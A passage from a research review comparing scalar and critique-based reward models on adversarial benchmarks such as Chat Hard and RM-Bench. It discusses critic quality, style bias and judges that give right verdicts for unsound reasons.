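The table lists some of the changes in Chat Hard accuracy, with the last column rounded to whole points. "Forum pairs first" means Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on the StackExchange data before the chat data.

| Method | Reward model | Without the method | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ critiques | 35B, 5,000 chat pairs | 69.3% | 71.5% | +2 |
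| GPT-4 Turbo critiques | 35B, 5,000 chat pairs | 69.3% | 79.6% | +10 |
| Crome | Gemma-2 9B, scalar | 58.9% | 65.8% | +7 |
| Crome | Gemma-2 2B, scalar | 38.3% | 53.6% | +15 |
| RRM | Gemma-2 9B, scalar | 58.9% | 69.2% | +10 |
| OffsetBias pairs | An existing reward model | 65.1% | 80.7% | +16 |
| Paraphrase penalty | Llama 3, human ratings | 70.6% | 66.4% | −4 |
| Forum pairs first | Qwen2.5 7B, about 7,000 chat pairs | 62.5% | 74.9% | +12 |

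These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the gains also depend on the base model and the amount of ordinary data. Crome's gain is roughly twice as large on the 2-billion-parameter model as on the 9-billion-parameter one, so the choice of base model matters about as much as the choice of method. Training first on forum pairs added 12 points when about 7,000 chat pairs followed, but only 4 when 800,000 did.

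The baselines also differ in how well they judge ordinary pairs. The plain reward models in the Crome, OffsetBias, paraphrase and forum experiments all scored above 90% on ordinary Chat pairs, but Ye and colleagues' plain model did not. A ten-point gain over that model on Chat Hard is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point gain over a reward model that works normally.

Critiques give the reward model more information each time it scores a response, but they also require more computation. The other methods add computation only during training, but the reward model must then detect faults without a critique. OffsetBias also has an advantage on Chat Hard, because some of its pairs come from a procedure like the one used to make a fifth of that test.

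Chat Hard scores don't show whether a reward model has become better at detecting quality or merely penalizes polish. In the two-feature illustration, raising a from 1 to 3 with b at 0.8 gives the right response a lead of 1.4, and so does lowering b to −0.2 with a at 1. Only the first change also helps on ordinary pairs. None of these studies applied both critiques and corrected data to the same base model, so we don't know whether their gains would add up. They might, because critiques mainly supply information about quality, while Crome's tied pairs mainly reduce the weight on everything else.

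## Do other reward models that use critiques do better on adversarial pairs?

Reward models that use critiques usually beat scalar models trained on the same data when the wrong response looks better. The gains are small on Chat Hard and much larger on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the richer style. But much of the RM-Bench gain comes from mathematics, and scalar models do better on some instruction-following tests.

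The evidence comes from matched comparisons and leaderboard comparisons. In a matched comparison, researchers train reward models with and without critiques from the same base model on the same preference pairs. In a leaderboard comparison, they test finished models from different developers. Those models also differ in size, training data and tuning, so a gap between them may have nothing to do with critiques.

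### One base model, five reward models

Yu and colleagues ran the fairest early comparison when they tested Critic-RM. They trained a standard scalar reward model, CLoud and their own version of Ye and colleagues' design from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same preference pairs as Critic-RM. The table shows accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
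|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| CLoud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Ye and colleagues' design | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

In this test, Ye and colleagues' design gained 2.3 points on Chat Hard, close to the 2.2 points they had found with Command R+ critiques. Their own plain model had failed on most ordinary Chat pairs, so its Chat Hard score was hard to interpret. The standard model in this test got 98.3% of the Chat pairs right, so a gain of about two points doesn't depend on a baseline that fails on ordinary pairs.

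These leads could still be due to chance, because the standard error on Chat Hard is about 2 points. CLoud leads the standard model by about five pairs, and Ye and colleagues' design leads by about ten. The better version of Critic-RM leads by about 23 pairs, which is more convincing. That lead exceeds two standard errors if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 130 pairs, which is probably the case because they share a base model and training pairs.

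Even so, 79.6% is the better of two results for Critic-RM. The other version scored 77.0%, barely more than Ye and colleagues' design. All four gains are measured against a single score for the standard model, so if that score was two points too low by chance, every gain on Chat Hard is overstated by two points.

The largest gains were on Safety, where both versions of Critic-RM beat the standard model by more than ten points. Safety contributes about twice as much as Chat Hard to Critic-RM's lead in overall accuracy, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well critiques protect against responses that exploit superficial features.

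Writing an assessment was not enough by itself to beat the standard scalar model. The same Llama model, used as an LLM judge without preference training, scored 70.2% on Chat Hard, four points below the scalar model. Combining critiques with a scalar head trained on preferences gave the best result.

Yu and colleagues also list other developers' finished models, and two scalar ones beat Critic-RM on Chat Hard. SteerLM-RM, which also has 70 billion parameters, scored 80.3%, and the Nemotron reward model, with 340 billion, scored 87.1%. A reward model can therefore score well on Chat Hard without critiques, and size and training data can matter more than the choice between the designs in the table. These are leaderboard comparisons, though, so they don't show that critiques are useless.

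The table covers only one amount of training data, so these results don't test whether critiques slow a decline. Critic-RM surpassed the standard model with 10% of the labels, but only in overall accuracy.

### What a score below chance means

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with scalar models trained on the same data, at two sizes. CLoud was more accurate on every part of RewardBench, by an average of 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points with 70 billion. On Chat and Safety, the smaller CLoud model was more accurate than the larger scalar one.

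Yet CLoud did badly on Chat Hard. In Ankner and colleagues' charts, the smaller model's accuracy is about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the larger model's is about 58%.

Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs alone must have been lower still, because 137 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard are not adversarial. A score of 45% is about 205 correct pairs. If the smaller model got 80% of the 137 non-adversarial pairs right, or 110 pairs, it would have got about 95 of the 319 adversarial pairs right, or 30%. On the same assumption, the larger model would have got 48% of the adversarial pairs right, no better than guessing.

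Critiques therefore raised CLoud's accuracy without making it robust. The scalar models were misled even more often, and critiques corrected some of their errors, but the smaller CLoud model still scored the misleading response higher most of the time. The claim that critiques "improve robustness" can be true even when the reward model is still too unreliable to distinguish a polished response from a good one.

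Yu and colleagues' CLoud model scored 75.6% on Chat Hard, nearly 18 points more than the original CLoud model of the same size. They started from a later Llama model that already followed instructions, and they used different preference pairs. In their matched comparison, the CLoud method added only 1.1 points.

Sampling more critiques doesn't seem to fix the errors on these pairs. When Yu and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 critiques instead of using one, Chat Hard accuracy went from 79.6% to 80.0% for the better Critic-RM and from 75.6% to 75.2% for CLoud, while Reasoning and Safety improved for both. Ankner and colleagues averaged up to 16 critiques and saw a benefit only on Reasoning, of at most 0.7 points. Averaging reduces random errors, so the remaining errors on Chat Hard are probably systematic, meaning that a model that overlooks the oven in the lasagne recipe in one critique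 will tend to overlook it in others.

### Matched comparisons on RM-Bench

The best recent matched comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained several reward models from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 examples. One was scalar and one was generative. LatentRM and the variant that rewarded the critic for its own written scores both combined a critic with a scalar head. They also tested the original Qwen3 model as a generative reward model without further training.

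The table shows the accuracy of other reward models that use critiques on RM-Bench. The right response has the richer style in the benchmark's easy comparisons, while the wrong response does in the hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 86.7% | 78.7% | 61.6% | 25.1 |
| Generative, untrained | 86.9% | 79.7% | 66.7% | 20.2 |
| Generative, trained | 86.2% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 10.3 |
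| Variant of LatentRM | 82.0% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 1.9 |
| LatentRM | 83.5% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 2.2 |

The trained generative model beat the scalar one by 14.3 points on hard comparisons, and LatentRM beat it by 19.7. The standard error is at most about 1.3 points for each score, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain gaps this large. The gains are concentrated on the hard comparisons, where style is misleading. On easy comparisons, where a preference for rich formatting helps, LatentRM scored slightly lower than the scalar model. We would expect this pattern if written reasoning makes a reward model less sensitive to style, and it is stronger evidence for that than a higher score on Chat Hard.

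Mathematics accounts for nearly 90% of the trained generative model's gain in average accuracy over the scalar model. It scored 19.8 points higher in mathematics, but only 3.1 higher in chat and 1.4 in code, and 1.7 lower in safety. The untrained model already scored 85.0% in mathematics, against 71.1% for the scalar model, so most of the advantage in that subject came from being able to write out the working.

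A reward model that can solve the problem doesn't need to rely on formatting to pick the right solution. Critiques help less on questions with no calculation to check, such as those about dinner or Schrödinger's cat. On chat, LatentRM did better than the plain generative model and scored 6.6 points higher than the scalar model.

Three features of the experiment limit its conclusions. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once. Before training, they removed the 40% of the original examples that small networks could most easily classify from simple text statistics, so even the scalar model learned from data with fewer shortcuts than usual. The scalar model also scored one response at a time, while the others read both responses together. Reading them together may account for some of the others' advantage, because it would make a difference between "superposition" and "entanglement" easier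 to notice.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, avoids this last problem. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to read two responses and output only the verdict, and compared it with versions that wrote out their reasoning first. When both kinds learned by imitation from about 9,000 examples, accuracy on RM-Bench was 74.8% without reasoning and 76.3% with it. On the full training data, the verdict-only model scored 75.4% and RM-R1 scored 79.1%, but RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The verdict-only model was not a scalar reward model, and these are overall scores rather than scores on hard comparisons. Still, a gain of 1.5 to 3.7 points suggests that written reasoning explains only part of the differences in Lee and colleagues' table.

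On RewardBench, the same changes added just 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the benefit of reasoning depends heavily on the test, even with the same models and data.

A scalar model can also become less sensitive to style without writing a critique. *RLBFF* (2025) compares two 8-billion-parameter scalar models trained on the same data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one that scores a response against a written principle. The ordinary model got 56.6% of hard comparisons right, and the principle-based model got 63.7%. The principle-based model was less accurate on easy comparisons (80.2%, compared with 82.9%), so its gap between easy and hard was 16.5 points instead of 26.3. The principle gives the model a criterion but doesn't describe the response, so the gain on hard comparisons didn't depend on a critic finding the fault.

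Some newer matched comparisons leave out scalar models. Li and colleagues trained generative models from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The Qwen model scored 62.3% on RewardBench 2 and 73.8% on RM-Bench when reinforcement learning rewarded only format and correct verdicts. It scored 65.4% and 75.1% with EnGRICH, which also rewards good reasons. The same change raised the Gemma model's scores by 4.2 and 2.1 points. Better supervision of the critiques thus improved the generative models, but we can't tell from this experiment how they would compare with a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

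Chen and colleagues' results on Chat Hard have the same limitation, because every version of their model wrote out its judgments. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% before any training as a reward model, 81.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and 83.1% with the full RM-R1 method. On the ordinary Chat pairs, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.5% with reinforcement learning alone but was 95.3% with the full method. Training improved the judgments on Chat Hard, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing them out.

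### What the leaderboards add

On RM-Bench, leaderboard comparisons mostly give the same result as matched ones. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, a family of generative reward models built on Qwen models. E-GRM first samples five quick answers and writes out its reasoning only if fewer than four agree. The table compares it with the two scalar models that beat Critic-RM on Chat Hard.

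| Reward model | Type | Chat Hard | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 340B | Scalar | 87.1% | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| SteerLM-RM, 70B | Scalar | 80.3% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| E-GRM, 7B | Generative | 74.8% | 79.5% | 59.5% |
| E-GRM, 14B | Generative | 80.6% | 82.9% | 68.5% |
| E-GRM, 32B | Generative | 83.3% | 86.0% | 70.7% |

Nemotron had the highest score on Chat Hard, but on RM-Bench it did only slightly better than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. SteerLM-RM was close to chance on RM-Bench whichever response had the richer style. Even the smallest E-GRM model did better than both on hard comparisons. So the high Chat Hard scores of these scalar models don't show that they resist superficial features in general.

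E-GRM's average scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench are within 0.3 points of RM-R1's at each model size. It skipped written reasoning for 58% of a set of mathematics problems and cut the average running time by 62% without losing accuracy. If that holds for other tasks, a reward model needs to write out its reasoning only for harder cases.

Other generative models show a similar contrast between benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues compared their two-turn model, which has 14 billion parameters, with INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion. INF-ORM scored higher on RewardBench (95.1% to 92.1%) but lower on RM-Bench (70.9% to 85.9%). J1, another judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict, scored 73.4% on RM-Bench with 8 billion parameters and 82.7% with 70 billion, according to figures Lee and colleagues collected.

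*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, whose 27-billion-parameter version starts from Gemma-2-27B and writes its own principles and critiques before it scores a response. It allows a closer comparison than most because Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, comes from the same family of base models. Xue and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM's Chat Hard accuracy as 78.3%, while the Skywork model scored 91.4%. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher, with 69.0% against 60.2% in Chen and colleagues' table. The two models' training data differ, which could explain either gap.

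Scalar models do better on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on both benchmarks by turning every question into a comparison of two responses, so these scores can't be compared with the official RewardBench 2 results.

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2, in pairs | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | Scalar | 79.7% | 72.4% |
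| Mix-GRM, 8B | Generative | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| RM-R1, 7B | Generative | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 16B | Generative | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose judge | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose judge | 92.1% | 91.4% |

Mix-GRM is Zhang and colleagues' own model, which learns to consider many criteria when judging matters of taste and to work through the problem when judging matters of fact. It scored ten points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench but two points lower on RewardBench 2. RM-R1 scored slightly higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench but 18 points lower on RewardBench 2. The two general-purpose models did far better than any of the small reward models on both tests, though developers had not trained them specifically for this task. They probably did better because of their general ability, so their scores provide little evidence about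 the value of critiques.

Even scores for the same model can vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues report that version 0.2 of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 72.4% on RM-Bench, while Lee and colleagues list it at 64.7%. That gap of nearly eight points is larger than many of the gaps between methods on leaderboards.

### Where scalar models do better

In Lee and colleagues' matched comparison, the scalar model did better than the trained generative model on some tests. Their held-out data included 480 adversarial pairs from OffsetBias, which also supplied some of the training pairs. They scored each correctly ordered pair +1 and each wrongly ordered pair −1, then averaged the scores. The scalar model averaged 0.807 (about 90% accuracy), the trained generative model 0.702 (about 85%), and LatentRM 0.887 (about 94%).

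The scalar model was thus better than the plain generative one at resisting the kinds of misleading responses it had seen in training, but much worse on RM-Bench, which it had not trained on. A developer who knows which tricks to expect could reasonably choose a scalar model, but reasoning seems more valuable when the misleading feature is new.

Results were also mixed on PPE Correctness, a set of difficult prompts. LatentRM scored 72.1% overall, the scalar model 65.8%, and the plain generative model 64.0%. On the instruction-following part, the scalar model scored 64.1%, higher than every model that wrote out its reasoning. LatentRM scored 55.4% and the plain generative model 52.3%.

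This is surprising, because critiques should be good at catching responses that don't do what the user asked. But it matches the scalar Skywork model's lead over general-purpose models on RewardBench 2's test of precise rules. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting strategies for each general-purpose model and kept the better score, so a single badly chosen prompt probably doesn't explain that lead. Language models may be bad at checking rules about letters or word counts, and then confidently state the wrong conclusion. Spotting LLMBar's off-topic responses requires no counting, so these results don't show that critiques would fail on them.

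Scalar models also seem to do better than generative ones at small sizes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scalar models won at 7 or 8 billion parameters but improved little at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Chen and colleagues similarly found that RM-R1's training helped larger models more. But the size at which generative models overtake scalar ones varies, since Lee and colleagues' generative model beat its scalar counterpart on RM-Bench with only 4 billion parameters.

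Scalar models also do well on long responses. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on responses that averaged about 3,000 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork came first with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. But on mathematical reasoning, most scalar models scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%.

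The ranking at the top is fragile because the winning model got 87.5% of the question-answering items right, while no other leading model scored above 62% except one in the same series. The benchmark is also not adversarial. Its better responses average 3,208 tokens and its worse ones 2,741, so a model that prefers longer responses would often choose correctly.

Huang and colleagues also ran a matched comparison, training scalar and generative models on 30,000 pairs divided into four groups by length. The scalar models' accuracy barely depended on which group they trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models generalise better across lengths.

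Some generative models failed for the more basic reason that they gave invalid answers or tied scores. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to find the best of four responses, but many small judges have learned only to compare two. One such judge, Skywork-Critic with 8 billion parameters, gave an invalid answer 69% of the time when choosing among the four and 74% when rating each one. Larger general-purpose models gave valid ratings but often tied several responses, which counted as an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it chose the best response directly and 40.8% when it rated them separately. A scalar head avoids both problems, which is one argument for designs that keep it, such as CLoud, Critic-RM and LatentRM.

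Huang and colleagues tested error detection directly by making two copies of a long response that differed in only one place, where one copy had a false statement or harmful phrase and the other had a correct or harmless counterpart. This kept style from deciding the comparison. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. Length affected a scalar Skywork model less, but its accuracy also depended on position and was highest when the error came late. The study tested only one model of each type, so the result may not hold for others, but it suggests that critics will miss more faults in long responses.

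## How much depends on the critic, and what if the critic is misled?

A critique helps only if it identifies a fault that the reward model would otherwise miss. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a weak critic made one reward model much less accurate on Chat Hard than it was without a critic, and only the two strongest critics helped every reward model. The polish that misleads reward models can also mislead strong critics, which often give bad reasons even when their verdicts are right.

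### Weak and strong critics

The table shows accuracy on Chat Hard for all six critics that Ye and colleagues tested with 5,000 training pairs. The last column gives the share of the critiques' content that was accurate, according to an automatic check against GPT-4's critiques.

| Critic | LLaMA-2 7B, base | Command 35B, base | Command R 35B | Accurate content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 69.3% | 73.9% | – |
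| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 49.3% | 69.5% | 71.7% | 63% |
| Command R | 65.6% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.3% | 68.6% | 72.8% | 71% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 65.6% | 67.3% | 75.4% | 69% |
| Command R+ | 69.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% | not reported |

The four weaker critics raised accuracy in six of their twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six. Most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The clear exception was a drop from 64.3% to 49.3% when the 7B reward model used critiques from LLaMA-2 7B Chat.

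Some of that fall may not be real harm, because a bias against polished responses had raised the 7B model's Chat Hard score, and the weak critiques seemed to reduce that bias. But the critiques also lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 38.8% on Safety and from 54.5% to 43.1% on Reasoning, where a change in how the model weighs polish is less likely to be the cause. Training could in principle teach a reward model to ignore useless critiques, but one pass through 5,000 pairs may be too short for that.

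Accuracy seems to matter more than coverage. Command R+'s critiques covered less of the content in GPT-4's critiques than Mixtral's did (61% against 66%), but they were more accurate and helped all three reward models more. Five critics are too few to establish a rule, though, and GPT-4's critiques are an imperfect standard. In early tests by Ye and colleagues, reward models trained on a small number of human critiques were slightly more accurate than those trained on GPT-4 Turbo's.

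A single critic's critiques also vary in quality, so Critic-RM filters its training pairs. Yu and colleagues found that skipping the filter lowered scores on Chat Hard in particular, but they charted only the overall scores, so the size of that loss is unknown. The loss probably occurs because a critic misled by polish praises responses that annotators rejected. Without the filter, the reward model is trained to write that praise, which leads to the wrong choice on most Chat Hard pairs.

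### Better reasoning or borrowed knowledge?

GPT-4 Turbo was a stronger model than any of the reward models that read its critiques, so the gain may have little to do with written reasoning. A critic that knows Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition can state that fact in a critique, but it could also use the fact to give a more accurate score without writing a critique. Training a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's judgements, known as distillation, doesn't require critiques.

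Ye and colleagues replied to this objection with another experiment. They reasoned that if the critic's knowledge were enough, the critic should do well as a judge on its own. When they prompted Command R+ to score each response from 0 to 10, it ranked only 27.7% of the Chat Hard pairs correctly. When it wrote a critique before each score, it ranked 36.4% correctly. Reward models that read its critiques got between 69.5% and 77.0%. Ye and colleagues treat the judge's accuracy as an upper limit on what distillation could achieve, and they take the judge's improvement with critiques as evidence that writing adds something beyond knowledge.

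Both arguments are weaker because ties counted as errors. Ties caused many of the judge's mistakes on Reasoning, where it scored only 6.7%, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many occurred on Chat Hard. If each tie counted as half a correct answer, the average result of a coin flip, the 27.7% could rise to as much as 63.8%.

Ties could also explain the improvement from writing critiques. Suppose the judge ranks 28 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 28 wrongly and ties the other 44. Writing critiques before scoring then breaks 18 of the ties at random, leaving 37 right, 37 wrong and 26 tied. The judge's accuracy has risen from 28% to 37%, close to the real figures, but it still ranks pairs no better than chance. Ye and colleagues did observe that critiques spread out the tied scores on Reasoning.

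Even without ties, a prompted score is a poor measure of Command R+'s ability to judge responses. The judge had no training on preferences, while the reward models were trained on 5,000 human labels. The plain 35B model got 69.3% with those labels alone. A fairer test would give the reward model Command R+'s score instead of its critique and measure how much of the gain remains.

The table of critics contains some better evidence, because a few of the critics were no stronger than the reward model. With critiques from LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a 7B reward model got 68 fewer Chat Hard pairs right. With critiques from Command R, the 35B base model got 12 fewer pairs right, and the reward model that started from Command R got 5 more. Critiques from an equally capable, untrained critic thus brought no measurable benefit.

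A trained critic can do better. Without a stronger teacher, Critic-RM beat the standard scalar model on Chat Hard by 2.5 or 5.1 points, depending on the version. Its filter used only the preference labels, which the scalar model had too. Training also improved the critic itself, at least on questions with definite answers. Yu and colleagues tested the critiques on CriticBench, which measures whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones in areas such as maths, code and common sense. The untrained model scored 80.8, the two versions of Critic-RM scored 88.3 and 87.9, and GPT-4 scored 78.8.

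Written reasoning probably helps somewhat without outside knowledge, and a stronger critic's knowledge adds more. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the Chat Hard scores of Ye and colleagues' three reward models by 6 to 10 points. These results are only roughly comparable with Critic-RM's, because the reward models and training data were different.

CLoud's results are harder to interpret, because its critic learned from a much larger model and could pass on some of that model's knowledge. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar head on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, average accuracy fell by 5.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.0 points at 70 billion. CLoud's own critiques had a significant advantage in every RewardBench category at both sizes, except Chat Hard at 70 billion.

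This mismatch between training and scoring critiques could also affect Ye and colleagues' design. If a developer trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and then switched to a smaller critic to save money, the reward model's performance could drop by more than one would expect from the difference in critique quality alone.

### Critics that fall for polish

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a critic makes the same mistake as a scalar reward model. The user asks for a description of a difficult decision. The right response is about extending a deadline on a construction project. The wrong one is longer and describes how a software team fixed a bug, which would answer a question about solving a problem instead. The standard scalar model scored the wrong response higher, at 0.56 to 0.27. So did Yu and colleagues' version of CLoud, at 0.66 to 0.46. CLoud's critique of the right response listed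 unnecessary details and a lack of depth as flaws. Its critique of the wrong response called the example clear, specific and engaging, and didn't mention that it was off topic.

Critic-RM scored the same two responses 0.97 and 0.07, and its critique pointed out that the second was about solving a problem. Yu and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method's strengths, so it isn't typical. The better version of Critic-RM got 90.0% of LLMBar's natural pairs right but 69.4% of the Neighbor pairs, whose wrong responses answer a similar but different request. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques corrected only two more of the 134 Neighbor pairs.

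Ankner and colleagues found that averaging several critiques helped CLoud only on the Reasoning pairs, and consistently only when responses were one or two sentences long. For longer responses in that group, accuracy declined once they averaged more than eight critiques.

Early judges that wrote critiques were highly prone to being misled by polished responses. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to produce critiques as well as verdicts. It got 70.0% of LLMBar's natural pairs right, but only 21% to 24% on three of the four adversarial subsets and 46.8% on the fourth, GPTOut. A small classifier that output only a verdict did better on all four, though it was above chance on only one. The researchers suggest that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text also comes to prefer it.

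Zeng, Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that reasoning could make even GPT-4 easier to mislead. They tried several prompts on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and the most useful addition was a short list of rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first.

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 to do | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict only | 73.1% |
| Follow the rules and give a verdict only | 80.8% |
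| Follow the rules and reason briefly before the verdict | 76.6% |
| Follow the rules and first list criteria for this request | 82.0% |
| Follow the rules and first write its own answer | 82.6% |

When GPT-4 reasoned first, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or about 12 pairs. That could be partly chance, but accuracy fell in all four subsets. Listing criteria or writing its own answer first did not lower accuracy and may have raised it slightly. GPT-4 did both before it compared the two responses, so their polish could not influence what it wrote. When it reasoned about the responses directly, its reasoning could lead it to favour the more attractive one. Several later designs use the same idea. For instance, Critic-RM solves a maths problem before it judges the solution.

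These results are now mostly out of date, because the GPT-4 of 2023 had no special training in long reasoning. Judges from 2025 and 2026 have that training, and polished writing sways them much less, though some still resist it better than others. On RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard comparisons was 15 points for the largest E-GRM model but only two for LatentRM.

Yu and colleagues ran a small test on the formatting flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. When they gave the wrong solutions the same format as the right ones, the standard scalar model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 80.3% to 76.9%. The two versions of Critic-RM lost 0.7 and 0.4 points. Critiques seem to have made the score depend more on the working and less on the format, at least in a subject where the critic can check the answer.

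Generative graders can also fail in cruder ways, and near-empty responses have fooled some of them.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge can choose the better response and still have been misled. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and offers bulleted advice. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge rightly prefers the first, but only because bullets are easy to scan. It would presumably still prefer the bulleted response if the bullets explained the amygdala instead.

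Lucky guesses are rare in mathematics, where there are many possible answers, but common when a judge has only two verdicts. Suppose a judge has a sound reason for its choice on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those right verdicts will be guesses.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, and counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the main points of the human explanation. By that standard, critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

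Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall accuracy on HelpSteer3 was about 80%, so guessing would account for a rate of about 25%. The rate may be higher partly because some sound critiques happened to differ from the human ones. But superficial reasons are also more reliable than guesses on ordinary pairs, because the better response is often better presented. On adversarial pairs, the same reasons will lead a judge to the wrong response.

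The rates depend heavily on who checks the reasons. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the correct label or on several human reviews, and then check whether each judge's reasons matched the main points. On HelpSteer3, this method found unsound reasons behind only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, less than half the other study's figure. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself. Comparisons between judges within one study are more trustworthy than any single rate.

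Lai and colleagues compared four models with and without extended reasoning before the verdict, and found that extended reasoning usually made the models' reasons sounder. On HelpSteer3, the rate of unsound reasons fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, and it also rose on the other two benchmarks. Accuracy barely reflected these differences. GPT-5's accuracy fell slightly with extended reasoning, from 77.5% to 76.0%.

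Models trained specifically as judges more often reached right verdicts for unsound reasons. On HelpSteer3, the generative reward model RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate, but it gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its right verdicts. Qwen3-14B, which was not trained as a judge, was about as accurate, at 74.1%, but gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of its right verdicts.

### Supervising the reasons

Training that rewards only the verdict can make the reasons worse. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B by rewarding every right verdict. They trained another with their R-Align method, which rewards a right verdict only if the reasons also match the reference explanation. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the match during training. In the table, "unsound" is the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons.

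| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 unsound | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% |

Rewarding the larger model only for its verdicts made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons clearly worse. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, the same training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% and left the rate of unsound reasons almost unchanged, at about 25%.

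Better reasons don't guarantee better verdicts either. On a third benchmark, PPE-Preference, both trained versions of the larger model were 65.7% accurate, though the rate of unsound reasons was 45.7% for one and 26.9% for the other.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect with EnGRICH's bonus for good reasons. Among a 12-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts, 25.8% had unreliable critiques without the bonus and 17.1% with it. The critiques contained fewer serious misjudgements, but their agreement with human critiques remained low, rising from 15.0 to 19.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

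*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also compared the wording of critiques from two reward models, one rewarded only for its verdicts and one also rewarded for resembling human critiques. The verdict-only model more often used general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "detailed". The other more often used "incorrect", "unrelated" and "asked", and its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in the verdict-only model's. General praise could describe a polished response that ignores the request, such as the lasagne recipe, while words like "incorrect" and "asked" are more useful for pointing out that the recipe needs an oven.

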